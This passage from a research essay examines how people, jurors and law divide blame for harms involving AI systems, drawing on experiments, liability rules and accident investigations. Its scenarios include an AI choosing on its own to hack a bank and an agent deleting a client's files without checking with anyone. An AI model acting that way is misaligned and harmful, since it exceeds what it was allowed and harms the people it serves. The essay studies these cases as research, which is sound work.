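The drop in Brown's blame from 87 to 50 doesn't show much about autonomy by itself, though. People may have blamed him less simply because he behaved better. In the version where he orders the hack, he is asking for a crime, and Carro and Lagnado call him "malicious". In the other two he does nothing illegal. The rise in the AI's blame from 47 to 74 is stronger evidence, because the AI did the same hacking in both versions and only its part in the decision changed.

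Swapping the roles helps to separate these explanations. A person who chose to hack scored 94 for blame, and an AI that made the same choice scored 74. A person who made the vague, harmless request for money scored 50, and an AI that asked a person the same thing scored 26. So participants didn't treat the AI as fully independent, even when they read that it had acted autonomously. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as free to refuse or depart from an instruction in a way that an AI isn't.

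### Adding the developer

The fourth study, again with about 160 people, includes the developer. In the version where Brown orders the hack, the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest ways of attacking banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where the AI chooses the hack, the developer hadn't tested it properly, and Brown went grocery shopping while the AI worked.

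Participants rated the developer's blame at 78 in the first of these stories and 82 in the other. When the AI chose the hack, they rated Brown's blame at 36, compared with 50 in the earlier study, even though he had now also left the AI unsupervised. The AI's blame hardly changed. Participants also thought the developer was better able to foresee the hack than the criminal who ordered it, possibly because Brown couldn't have known whether the AI would succeed.

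Carro and Lagnado say these results run counter to the idea of a responsibility gap, because people still held humans responsible for what a highly autonomous system did. That fairly describes what people think, but Matthias's claim was about whether blaming anyone would be just, and a survey can't settle that.

A score of 82 is discouraging for a company hoping that its AI's autonomy will protect it. But the developer behaved badly in both stories, so the study can't show how people treat a developer that tested its system carefully and was still surprised. Such a developer is the most likely to raise the autonomy defence sincerely. The stories also don't include a separate deployer, which is the company with the most to lose in the backup case.

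The fifth study divided the AI into a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the AI system chose the hack, the tool scored 79 for blame, the language model 70, and Brown 28. Brown had scored 50 in the second study, where he did exactly the same thing. An engineer who accurately explains a system's components may therefore unintentionally make its user look less guilty, though presumably only if the audience follows the explanation.

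These comparisons between studies are weaker than those within each study, because Carro and Lagnado recruited the groups at different times and the average age was about 38 in the second study but 45 or 46 in the last two. Something other than the developer or the extra component might explain part of the drop.

### When the AI is a colleague

Nyilasy and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Their four studies, with 1,801 participants in total, are set in a bank where two colleagues process loan applications. For some participants both colleagues are human, and for others one is an AI system. An audit finds that the team has made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or falsifying their financial details, but nobody knows which colleague was responsible. Participants divided the responsibility using a slider that ran from 0 to 100.

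People consistently put more responsibility on a human who worked with an AI than on one who worked with another human, by 7 to 14 points. When participants judged somebody else's team, they gave a worker with a human colleague 51 to 55 points, close to an even split, and a worker with an AI colleague about 65. The gap was roughly the same whether the mistake was a filing error that made another team work some overtime or something as serious as falsified finances.

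The gap also appeared when participants imagined themselves in the job, which is surprising because people usually prefer to blame someone else. In the first study, participants with an AI colleague rated their own blame at 48, slightly below the middle of the scale, while those with a human colleague rated theirs at 41. In the later studies, the ratings with an AI colleague were higher, at 56 and 59.

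Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. They argue that people assume an AI at work operates within limits set by others, whereas its human colleague could question or override it. When they asked 602 participants who had more freedom in the job, the human scored about 70 when working with an AI and 53 when working with another human. This perception statistically accounted for about 5 points of the 12-point difference in responsibility in that study. Participants also thought the AI had less of a mind than a human colleague, but this didn't predict how they assigned responsibility. A threat to their worth as employees didn't explain the effect either, because participants with an AI colleague didn't feel significantly more threatened than those with a human one.

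The explanation is plausible but uncertain. Nyilasy and colleagues measured how autonomous the AI seemed instead of varying it, so the causation might run the other way. Someone who has decided that the loan officer is responsible may then describe her as having had more freedom, as Alicke would predict. They also didn't preregister the studies, meaning they didn't publish their planned analysis before collecting the data. More than half of the effect remains unexplained.

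The two sets of experiments can be reconciled by comparing what participants were told. Carro and Lagnado say that the AI "took the initiative" and chose the crime by itself. Nyilasy and colleagues say only that the team made a mistake. Their participants have to guess who made it, and they probably imagine ordinary office software that does what somebody configured it to do. So people blame an AI more when they learn that it made the harmful choice, and they tend to assume that a human made it when they aren't told.

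A robot experiment by Furlough and colleagues gives some support to the idea that calling a system autonomous changes whom people blame. According to Stedtler and Leventi's *Who is responsible?* (2025), participants who read that a robot was not autonomous blamed it about as much as the surroundings, while those who read that it was autonomous blamed it almost as much as its human partner. That is a large effect for a description, but the two descriptions differed in what they said the robot could do, not just in the words they used for the same robot.

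In the backup case, anyone who read the agent's log would see that the technician never mentioned the folder, and would probably blame the agent more and the technician less. Someone who heard only that a technician "using AI" had lost a client's files might well do the reverse.

### Why earlier experiments disagree

Earlier studies of self-driving car crashes disagreed in the same way. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about crashes that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control of the car. People put more blame on whichever one had made an error, but when both had, they blamed the machine less than the human. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, gave 198 people stories about human and machine drivers who made mistakes and crashed. Participants blamed the machines more than the humans for the same mistakes.

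The 2020 and 2021 papers share an author, Awad, so different research teams can't fully explain the difference in results. Readers of the 2020 stories could compare two drivers in the same car, and could think that the human should have corrected the machine. Each reader of the 2021 stories judged only human drivers or only machine drivers, with no second driver to share the blame. Whom people blame depends a good deal on who else is in the story.

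Blame also depends on what people expect of a machine. Carro and Lagnado report that in a 2015 experiment by Malle and colleagues, people blamed a robot more than a human for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several. They also report that in an agricultural scenario by Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer (2021), a robot received less blame than a human or a corporation for the same decision.

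The results also depend on how researchers ask about blame. Participants who rate each party separately can blame everyone, but those who divide 100 points among the parties must take any points they give the AI from someone else, even if their opinion of that person or company hasn't improved. Joo's early 2022 experiments show how much this can affect the result.

In one study, some of the 163 participants read that the AI deciding who got COVID-19 vaccines first was a tall 30-year-old called Tay, who liked hiking and had a dog. The others read about an AI system without these details. The details raised the AI's fault rating from 2.4 to 3.0 on a seven-point scale but didn't lower anyone else's. The company's rating rose from 5.6 to 6.0, although that difference could easily be chance.

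In one study by Joo, 101 participants divided 100 points of blame after reading that an AI had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. When the AI had no personality, it received 6 points and the company received 29. When it was called Tony and described as "a fun-loving guy" who played guitar, it received 10 and the company received 23. This suggests a company could use its AI as a scapegoat, but the result is fragile. Joo tested only for a change in the predicted direction, and even then the difference barely passed the usual threshold for significance. She also advises caution because the effect on the company appeared only when participants had to divide a fixed total.

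Jurors, however, divide blame in much the same way when they apply comparative fault, so Joo's 100 points may be a better guide to a verdict than separate ratings, while separate ratings may be a better guide to a company's reputation. Having to split a fixed total also can't explain every drop in blame, because Brown's blame fell in Carro and Lagnado's studies when other parties appeared, even though participants could give everybody 100.

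People who blame an AI system don't always blame its developer less. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants who justified their ratings by stressing an AI system's agency blamed its developer more, and those who rejected the idea of blaming a machine tended to blame the developer less. Some people may be more inclined to blame in general, while others may think the developer is at fault for releasing a machine that makes its own decisions. The correlation doesn't show which explanation is right, but it counts against the view that blame simply moves from the developer to the machine.

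*When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021) reports eight experiments in which consumers reacted less negatively to a brand when an algorithm caused the harm than when a human did. The paper's explanation is that consumers saw the algorithm as having little capacity to intend or act, so they held it, and therefore the brand, less responsible. This is the opposite of the reasoning companies appear to rely on. If this explanation is right, a company that gives its chatbot a name and a personality may be blamed more when the chatbot fails.

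Other research on customer service also suggests that people hold the company responsible. *Users taking the blame?* reports that people who experienced a service robot's failure rated the firm's responsibility at 5.7 on average, compared with 4.6 among people who experienced a success. Ratings of the robot's responsibility didn't rise significantly. A 2024 review, *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, describes a similar result, in which customers held a robot less responsible than a human employee for the same mistake and thought the company should bear more of the responsibility. But it also cites research in which people were less outraged, and blamed the organisation less, when an algorithm discriminated than when people did.

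People may also judge themselves differently from others. The last study by Nyilasy and colleagues compared the two viewpoints directly, and participants gave an imagined colleague paired with an AI 64 points and themselves 56. This difference is ordinary self-protection, added to the general effect. Joo, however, cites a 2024 study by Dong and Bocian in which people who made decisions jointly with an AI claimed responsibility for good outcomes and assigned responsibility for bad ones to the AI. A real employee whose job is at risk may have much more reason to do that than a volunteer imagining a scenario at a bank.

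### The same facts in different words

None of this shows that the word "autonomous" has an effect by itself. In most of the experiments, the researchers changed what happened, or what the machine was like, along with the description. A company writing a press release usually can't change what happened, so researchers have to hold the facts fixed to learn whether its phrasing matters.

Psycholinguists have tested how wording affects blame for accidents involving people. In a study by Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky, participants read about a Mrs. Smith whose tablecloth catches fire in a restaurant. In one version she "toppled the candle", and in the other "the candle toppled" as she reached for her napkin. Those who read the first version blamed her more and thought she should pay more. A preregistered replication in 2022 found the same effect. Leaving a person out of the sentence can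 therefore reduce the blame on that person, and "our agent deleted the data" may reduce blame on the company in the same way.

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, came closest to testing this for AI. They had 122 American students read about Dr. A.I., a language model made by a company called Health A.I. The model recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold, which put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version of the story, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". The other version described the system as something the company had made and used. The students then rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were.

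Average responsibility ratings were almost the same whether or not the AI was the grammatical subject. The AI scored 50 when it was the subject and 49 when it wasn't. The company scored slightly higher when the AI was the subject, at 72 compared with 69. Petersen and Almor found an effect only with a statistical model that included each person's reported experience with AI. In that model, people with little experience held the AI more responsible when it was the subject. Petersen and Almor also conclude that everybody held the company less responsible when the AI was the subject.

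The study's conclusion about the company goes further than its evidence. In a model of that type, the effect of wording depends on the reader's experience, so the headline figure applies to people at one particular level of experience, not to the average reader, whose rating went the other way. The sample is also small. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads puts the true effect of the wording on the company's score anywhere between a fall of about 5 points and a rise of about 11. That range excludes a huge effect, but not a modest one that would matter for public relations.

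The two versions also differed in their facts, since only one says outright that the AI made an error. Both end with the families preparing a lawsuit against Health A.I., which is a strong hint about who is responsible and might have outweighed any effect of the wording. Familiarity with AI had a much bigger effect than wording. The quarter of participants with the least experience gave the AI 60 on average, and the quarter with the most gave it 34.

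Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the effect of humanlike language on a larger sample of 815 Americans. They edited published articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions, one with humanlike language and one without. One article either calls it a mystery how the models "think and make the decisions they do" or refers to the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI from most to least responsible in small scenarios, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours.

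Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data and, unlike ordinary significance tests, can provide evidence that a difference is absent or very small. Across both technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect of humanlike wording on the ranking of any of the three parties. For language models alone, the evidence was clear for the developer but inconclusive for the user and the AI.

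One group read articles about AI catastrophes instead. Their opinion of AI's effect on society became much worse, so a single reading session can change minds, but they still ranked users and developers much as before. Rankings are a crude measure, since someone can lose a lot of confidence in a company without moving it from second place to first. More importantly, the wording about how models "think" was in the background articles, while the account of the restaurant's mistake was plain.

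An earlier study, *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), found a strong effect from describing an AI as an actor, but on credit rather than blame. Participants gave the AI more responsibility for a work of art if they read about an AI artist than if they read about a human artist using a tool. Those descriptions suggest different facts about who made the work, so it's hard to say how much the language contributed.

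### Headlines, statements and apologies

*Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures* (Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing news coverage and company statements. In the study, 586 Americans read a news story about a fictional airline whose chatbot had failed. The story blamed the airline, the chatbot, its developer or the customers, depending on the version. Participants then read a statement in which the airline blamed its customers, with or without expressing sympathy for them.

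When the airline expressed sympathy for the customers it blamed, its reputation was rated about 4.3 out of 7, whichever party the journalist had blamed. Without the sympathy, the rating was 4.0 if the news story had also blamed customers and 3.5 if it had blamed anyone else. So a company can blame its users with less damage to its reputation if it sounds sorry for them or if the press already agrees. The study measured the airline's reputation and people's sympathy for it, not how much blame it deserved. No airline in the study blamed its AI or admitted fault, so the results can't show whether saying "the chatbot acted on its own" would have worked any better.

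In a smaller study, the same researchers had 58 people read one of these news stories and then asked them who was responsible. Their answers varied widely, with no consensus on the party the journalist had named.

Chatbots can also apologize for their own mistakes. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to choose between three kinds of apology for a chatbot's mistake: a bare "I'm sorry", one that showed sympathy, and one that explained the cause. People generally preferred the explanation, but after a sexist career suggestion they preferred the sympathetic version. The explanatory apology in that case referred to "my biased assumption", which makes the chatbot sound at fault, but the researchers did not ask people whom they blamed.

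Other studies measure trust. According to *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* (2025), several found that a machine repairs trust better by accepting responsibility than by blaming outside circumstances, but others found that accepting responsibility can fail to repair it. None of these studies tests whether the machine's acceptance of responsibility makes the company seem less responsible. It might, since a customer who gets an apology from a chatbot may never think to ask the company for one.

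Freire and colleagues worry that phrases such as "the AI decided" subtly make the people behind a system seem less in control, and that companies could use this to evade blame. They say that the effects of humanlike descriptions still need to be studied in controlled research and in research that follows people over time. A useful experiment would give every participant the same log of a single incident, such as the deleted backup. Some would read that "our agent acted autonomously", some that "our product deleted the folder", and some that "we released a product that could delete folders without asking". Participants would rate the deployer, the developer, the technician and the agent separately, and then divide the $100,000 loss among them. The experiment would need many more than 122 participants.

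### What invented stories leave out

Most of these researchers recruit English-speaking volunteers online, so their results may not apply to other populations. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* describes an experiment in which someone named Robin wrote a blog post containing harmful disinformation. Whether Robin had used a language model affected how much people in Britain blamed Robin, but the effect was borderline in China and not significant in the United States. A result from a combined sample of British and American volunteers could therefore be partly due to the British participants.

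The stories also present as fact things that a real company would dispute. Carro and Lagnado's story begins with "Investigations confirmed" and tells participants exactly what Brown typed and what the AI did next. After a real incident, people hear competing accounts, and much of the evidence is on the company's servers. The company's wording probably has the most influence while readers can't check it. If so, experiments that supply all the facts will underestimate the effect of a press release, although they may be a good guide to a trial where the log is in evidence.

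Opinions about AI are changing as well. Joo collected her data before ChatGPT existed, and participants in her study of several real-life scandals gave the AI an average of only 8 points out of 100. Many more people have since used agents that book, buy and delete things. If they now assume that an AI at work makes its own choices, the extra blame that Nyilasy and colleagues found for the AI's human coworker should shrink. Petersen and Almor's results suggest instead that people who know AI better are less inclined to blame it at all.

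The participants also faced no consequences for their answers. Someone who assigns an AI 74 of 100 points of blame doesn't have to explain how it will repay the bank, or tell the bank's customers that they will receive less because a program can't pay. A juror would have to do both, and might divide the blame quite differently.

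## Where blame goes when the AI system cannot legally carry it

A verdict form has no line for the AI system, so real verdicts can't show whether jurors would have blamed it or who ends up with that blame. Nguyen and colleagues looked for it in a preregistered experiment with 199 American mock jurors, using the story about the restaurant owner's agent and three others:

- A fan makes fake recordings of an influencer crying that she has been kidnapped, some of them without AI, and a scammer plays one to her husband.
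- A man with a kidney condition follows a friend's AI-written diet plan, adds the friend's own suggestion to fast, and ends up in hospital.
- An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces long excerpts for strangers.

In each story, the victim loses $100,000 and sues the user and the company that developed and deployed the system. The mock jurors first learned a simplified test for legal fault, based on carelessness, causation and foreseeability. Each juror then judged two of the four stories in three rounds.

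1. They divided the fault, as percentages, among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system.
2. They learned that the AI system isn't a legal person, and divided the fault among the other three.
3. They learned the rules that turn fault into money and divided it again, while a calculator showed what each defendant would owe.

### Who blamed the system

In the first round, 36% of the jurors gave the AI system some fault in at least one story. The system received some fault in 97 of 389 verdicts, counting each juror's answer to each story as a separate verdict. The share was about 40% for the leaked novel and 37% for the deleted records, but only 16% for the kidnapping scam and 10% for the diet. In the scam and diet stories, nothing showed that the company's product had contributed to the harm.

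One juror assigned 65% of the fault to the agent that deleted the records, because it hadn't checked with anyone, and none to the company, because "it wasn't directly involved in the deletion". No lawyer had suggested this autonomy defence. Another juror assigned the same agent 35% but noted that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

How humanlike jurors considered AI was only weakly related to how much they blamed it. They rated how well the AI systems they use can plan and control themselves, and how much those systems can feel pain or pleasure. The correlations between these ratings and the fault they gave the AI were 0.12 and 0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and both could easily be chance. The result about feelings is hard to interpret because two-thirds of the jurors answered zero to both the pain and pleasure questions, so their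 ratings varied little.

### Two measures of blame leakage

Blame leakage means blame first placed on the AI system moves to the victim or user instead of the deployer. Measuring it requires a benchmark for where the blame should have gone, and Nguyen and colleagues use two.

The absolute measure assumes that the deployer should take on all of it. If *a* is the AI system's share in the first round, and Δ is the change in a party's share between the first round and the second, then:

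**absolute leakage = Δ(victim) + Δ(user) = *a* − Δ(deployer)**

The proportional measure assumes that the juror simply removes the AI system and scales the other shares up to 100. A party that started with a share *s* should then have 100*s* / (100 − *a*). If *E* is the party's actual second-round share minus that benchmark, then:

**proportional leakage = *E*(victim) + *E*(user) = −*E*(deployer)**

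American courts often rescale the remaining shares in a similar way when a defendant can't pay. In a 1983 hospital case, a California appeals court raised the remaining defendants' shares from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%.

Three jurors divided blame for the leaked novel identically in the first round, giving the author 10%, the deployer 40%, the editor 35% and the AI system 15%. In the second round, one of them moved all 15 of the AI system's points to the deployer, which counts as no leakage on either measure. Another scaled up the other three shares in proportion and rounded them, giving the author 12%, the deployer 47% and the editor 41%. The author and editor gained 8 points between them, which counts as absolute leakage but not proportional leakage.

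The third juror assigned 25 points to the author, 30 to the deployer and 45 to the editor. The author's share rose by 15 points and the editor's by 10, so the absolute leakage is 25. The proportional benchmarks are 11.8 for the author, 47.1 for the deployer and 41.2 for the editor. The author is 13.2 points above the benchmark and the editor 3.8, so the proportional leakage is about 17 points. The AI system's share was only 15 points, so this juror must also have taken 10 points off the deployer's original share. "Leakage" is a slightly misleading name for that, since the juror seems to have reconsidered the whole case.

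Ignoring very small changes, Nguyen and colleagues found absolute leakage in 71 of the 97 verdicts that blamed the AI system, or 73%. The blame went only to the user in 31 of them, only to the victim in 23, and to both in 17. They found proportional leakage in 26 of 95 verdicts, or 27%. (The other two had put all the fault on the AI system, which left no proportions to preserve.)

A juror whose view of the three remaining parties has not changed will usually show absolute leakage, so the 73% mostly shows that few jurors treat a deployer as answerable for everything its system does. The 27% is better evidence that removing the AI system hurts victims and users in particular, but it isn't a net figure because it leaves out jurors who moved extra blame to the deployer. The experiment also had no group that repeated the task with the AI system still on the list, so some of the jurors counted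 in the 27% might have changed their minds anyway. And 25 of the 97 verdicts came from the two stories in which nothing tied the company's product to the harm, where moving blame to the user may have been right.

### What the leak costs the victim

The author lost a $100,000 book deal. This is the most he could collect under comparative fault, given each juror's second-round division:

| Author / deployer / editor | Both defendants can pay | Editor can't pay, each owes only its own share | Editor can't pay, joint and several liability | Editor can't pay, joint liability only from 51% fault |
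|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 55 / 35 | $90,000 | $55,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| 12 / 47 / 41 | $88,000 | $47,000 | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| 25 / 30 / 45 | $75,000 | $30,000 | $75,000 | $30,000 |

If the editor has no money and each defendant owes only its own share, the author receives $25,000 less under the third juror's division than under the first's. Joint and several liability reduces that loss to $15,000, because the author can collect the editor's share from the company but still can't recover the share of blame that moved to himself. Where joint liability starts at 51% of the fault, the difference grows to $60,000, because only the first juror assigns the company enough fault to trigger it.

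A rule that bars recovery for victims with 50% or more of the fault changes nothing here, because the author's share never exceeds 25%. It could easily matter in the story about the deleted records, where jurors gave the victim 41% on average in the second round. Suppose a juror starts with 43% for the victim, 22% for the deployer, 20% for the user and 15% for the AI system. If the deployer takes on the AI's share, the victim recovers $57,000. If the juror instead divides the AI's share proportionally among the other three, the victim's share rises to 50.6% and the victim recovers nothing, even though the juror's opinion of the victim hasn't changed.

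These rules require more precision than jurors seem to have. Nguyen and colleagues used each juror's answers about obligation and prevention to predict which party would get more fault. In the second round, the predicted party got at least as much as the other in 84% of comparisons. But when a juror's answers were identical for two parties, the parties' shares came within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time. Jurors can apparently judge who was more at fault much more reliably than they can judge whether a victim's share should be 49% or 51%.

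### Whether jurors adjust the facts once they see the money

A juror who learns that a victim 50% at fault recovers nothing might assign the victim 49% instead. Nguyen and colleagues expected some jurors to do this, so in the third round they taught two-thirds of the jurors a rule with a threshold and the rest rules without one.

Few jurors crossed a threshold. Those who had learned about one did so in 10 of 258 verdicts (3.9%). The others, measured against thresholds they had never heard about, did so in 3 of 131 (2.3%). Together, the four rules raised the proportion of verdicts on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points, a small effect that was barely statistically significant. No single rule had a significant effect.

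The most informative test was of joint and several liability, under which a deployer with even 1% of the fault can owe everything the victim is due. Jurors had assigned the deployer no fault in 58 verdicts before they learned this rule, and afterward they assigned it some fault in only two of those. The evidence about the other rules is more limited. For contributory negligence, only 23% of verdicts started in the range where a juror would have been much tempted to cross the rule's threshold.

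Jurors gave no explanation for five of the ten verdicts that crossed a threshold, and their explanations for the other five didn't mention the threshold or its effect on the victim's award. In one, the juror lowered the victim's share of the blame from 50% to 49% and called it "a small adjustment". In another, the juror raised the share of the deployer of the system that leaked the novel from 10% to 51%, assuming it had led the editor to think the manuscript would be safe, which isn't in the story. The closest any juror came to mentioning money was writing that the deployer "should be fined at a higher rate". Real juries may cross thresholds more often. Eli Best and John Donohue reported in 2012 that juries in states with a 51% bar were less likely to put a victim above 50% than juries in states without one, though the states may differ in other ways.

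The mock jurors were also unlike a real jury. All had at least a bachelor's degree and had completed at least 100 earlier studies on Prolific. They read a paragraph about each case, heard no witnesses, and decided alone. By a rough calculation, the true rate of proportional leakage among people like them is between 18% and 37%.

Deliberation could push the results either way. If one juror wanted to blame the agent, another might answer that the agent *is* the company's product, which would keep the blame on the company. But at trial the company's lawyer would argue that the user and victim were careless, which even California's ban on the autonomy defence allows. Real jurors also never get a form that lets them blame the AI system first. A better test would give one group a form that lists the system and another group a form that doesn't, and have each group deliberate in panels of twelve.

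### Adding the system's share to the deployer's

One remedy would let jurors blame the system and then hold the deployer liable for the system's share. American courts already hold employers liable for their employees' share in this way. *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania appeal that Panella (2021) decided for a pedestrian, Keith Spencer, clearly shows how much this can matter.

A labour union had given its employee Tina Johnson a car for work. Her husband, who was drunk and had a suspended licence, took the keys and hit Spencer with the car, causing permanent brain injuries. The jury put 36% of the fault on the husband, 19% on Tina Johnson and 45% on the union, and awarded nearly $13 million. Under Pennsylvania's Fair Share Act, a defendant normally owes only its own share unless it has at least 60% of the fault, so the trial judge held the union liable for about $5.8 million. The appeal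 court added Tina Johnson's 19% to the union's 45%, which brought the union's share to 64% and made it liable for the whole award.

The same arithmetic raises the deployer's share for the leaked novel from 40% to 55%, which passes a 51% threshold but not Pennsylvania's. The rule would also remove any advantage to the deployer of describing its system as autonomous, because the deployer would owe more as jurors assigned more fault to the system.

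The rule faces serious objections, though. An AI system isn't a legal person, so a legislature would have to create the rule. A careful company could also have to pay because of a juror's mistaken hunch. In the kidnapping story, the police never found out whether the scammer's recording came from the AI tool or from ordinary software, yet 15 verdicts assigned some fault to the AI system.

It's also unclear whose "employee" an agent is. The agent that deleted the shop's records was working for the restaurant owner at the time. Such questions can be awkward, as they were in *Spencer*. Tina Johnson was at a family event but on call at all hours, and nobody had asked the jury whether she was acting as an employee. The court resolved the doubt in Spencer's favour because he had won the verdict.

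The *Panella* court also reasoned that the Fair Share Act applies only when the victim's own fault is an issue in the case. Lesinski and Haas (2021), in *Does the Fair Share Act Apply to Faultless Plaintiffs?*, call the decision "alarming" for defendants, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) supported a request for a rehearing, which the court refused. According to Marshall Dennehey's *Reshaping Applicability of the Pennsylvania Fair Share Act*, the court's reading of the Act arguably wasn't binding, but Pennsylvania courts have followed it. A Pennsylvania defendant that blames the victim can therefore reduce the award and may also limit its liability to its own share.

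### Joint liability for careless deployers and users

Nguyen and colleagues propose a narrower rule. If two or more parties carelessly deployed or used a generative AI system and together accidentally caused a single harm, each should be jointly and severally liable. They note that Nevada and Oregon, which generally make each careless defendant pay only its own share, keep joint liability for some kinds of pollution. The European Union's new product rules also let a victim hold several liable companies jointly responsible. Nguyen and colleagues argue from their third round that jurors wouldn't invent fault to make a rich company pay, and the 58 verdicts support that argument reasonably well.

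In the leaked novel case, this exception would raise the author's recovery under the third juror's division from $30,000 to $75,000 if the editor can't pay. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it would have no effect in the 23 verdicts where the AI's blame moved only to the victim, and that it could be expensive for small companies.

*Pennsylvania Court Rules Judges Should Not Simply Divide Liability Equally Among Defendants*, in the Syracuse Law Review, describes the usual complaint about joint liability, that a defendant with a small part of the fault may have to pay for others who can't. In one case, a jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to the driver. Under joint liability, a company with 33% of the fault could owe three times its share. The proposal also covers users. If the deployer were a bankrupt start-up and the editor owned a house, the editor could owe the author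 the full $75,000. That outcome is hard to reconcile with the worry that ordinary users absorb too much blame.

### Colorado's division between developers and deployers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) sets a fault rule for a much smaller group of cases, those in which an automated system materially influences a decision about something like a job, loan, housing, insurance or health care. When someone sues over such a decision under the state's anti-discrimination laws, the court must divide fault between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The section doesn't allow fault to be assigned to the claimant unless existing law already does. A company can't defend itself by pointing out that it used an automated system, so jurors who blame the software must assign that fault to the developer, the deployer or both.

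The bill also voids contract terms that make one company cover liability for the other's discrimination. A large developer therefore can't use its contract to pass its share of the liability to a small employer, which limits the contractual solution that Nguyen and colleagues expect.

But the section creates no new joint liability. Suppose an applicant wins $100,000 over a biased hiring tool, and the employer is 70% at fault and the tool's developer 30%. If the developer has gone bankrupt, the applicant may collect only $70,000. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists the division of fault among the law's "business-friendly provisions". A developer also escapes liability under the section when a deployer uses the system in a way the developer didn't intend, advertise or agree to, which gives developers a reason to describe intended uses narrowly.

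The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI might delay it, and LawFuel reported that a court had paused enforcement during the case. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave January 1 as the start date. A pause in enforcement by the attorney general may not affect the fault rule much, because that rule applies to lawsuits under older anti-discrimination laws.

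A bigger limitation is that Colorado's new law protects victims in the cases where jurors are least likely to blame them. Few people would partly blame a rejected job applicant for a biased hiring tool. The shop owner who ignored two emails about backing up his data is much easier to blame, and the law does not protect him.

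## Whether people who relied on automation are at fault

The shop owner is easy to blame because he had two chances to save his data and took neither. People who supervise an automated system are even easier to blame, because they have a chance to stop nearly every mistake it makes. When a self-driving car hits someone, an investigator can usually find a moment when the person behind the wheel could have braked. Whether that person is at fault depends on how realistic that chance was.

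### Blaming the nearest person

In 1977 the psychologist Lee Ross named the "fundamental attribution error", the habit of attributing what other people do to their character and giving too little weight to their circumstances. He and two colleagues demonstrated it with a quiz in which randomly chosen students wrote difficult questions from their own knowledge and other students tried to answer them. Onlookers rated the questioners much more knowledgeable than the contestants, even though the questioners had the advantage of choosing the topics. Someone who reads that a driver ran a stop sign may make the same mistake, because the carelessness is obvious and the news story probably leaves out the hours in which the car steered itself without trouble.

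People may also be more inclined to blame someone when the harm is serious. In 1966, Elaine Walster's participants heard about a man whose parked car rolled down a hill, and held him more responsible when the consequences were worse. She suggested that a terrible accident is less frightening if it was somebody's fault. Kelly Shaver couldn't reproduce the result in 1970. His participants were more lenient towards a person who resembled them, perhaps because they could imagine needing the same leniency. Jerry Burger pooled 22 such studies in 1981 and found a weak tendency to blame people more for worse accidents, which reversed when participants resembled the person involved. Jurors who use driver assistance every day might therefore judge a distracted driver more leniently than jurors who have never tried it.

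In *Behind Human Error* (1994), the safety researcher David Woods and colleagues argue that "human error" is a judgement people make after an accident, when they know how things turned out, and that it tends to end an inquiry where it should start. Sidney Dekker's *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* advises investigators to ask why an action made sense to the person at the time, since people rarely intend to cause accidents. In the backup case, an inquiry that stops at "technician error" gets the technician sacked. Asking Dekker's question might reveal that the agent had cleaned dozens of drives without a problem and never showed anyone a list of what it was about to delete.

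A problem with this approach is that it excuses everybody if applied consistently. The engineers who left out the confirmation prompt also had reasons, such as a deadline or customers who complained about pop-ups, and so did their managers. The reasoning ends up close to Matthias's conclusion that nobody is to blame. Dekker replies that learning from an accident and holding people to account are different jobs, and both are necessary. Negligence law offers a compromise, since jurors deciding whether someone behaved reasonably can take a badly designed product into account.

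### The moral crumple zone and Air France 447

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of a complex system can take the blame for a failure they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Operators can end up in this role without anyone planning it, although a company could plan it.

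One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall (a loss of lift from the wings). One pilot pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and about four minutes later it hit the water. Elish points out that automation had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand, and that they had to take over when they most needed that practice. News coverage focused on the pilots' mistakes.

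According to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026), French accident investigators found that the crew had mishandled the sensor problem and pushed the aircraft into a stall. Other crews had encountered the same icing and landed safely. Both sides can use this, since it suggests that pilots could cope with the problem and that the companies had warning of it.

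In 2019, French investigating judges dismissed the case against Airbus and Air France over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. A trial court acquitted both companies in 2023. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that the court found some imprudence but "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident. On May 21, 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter.

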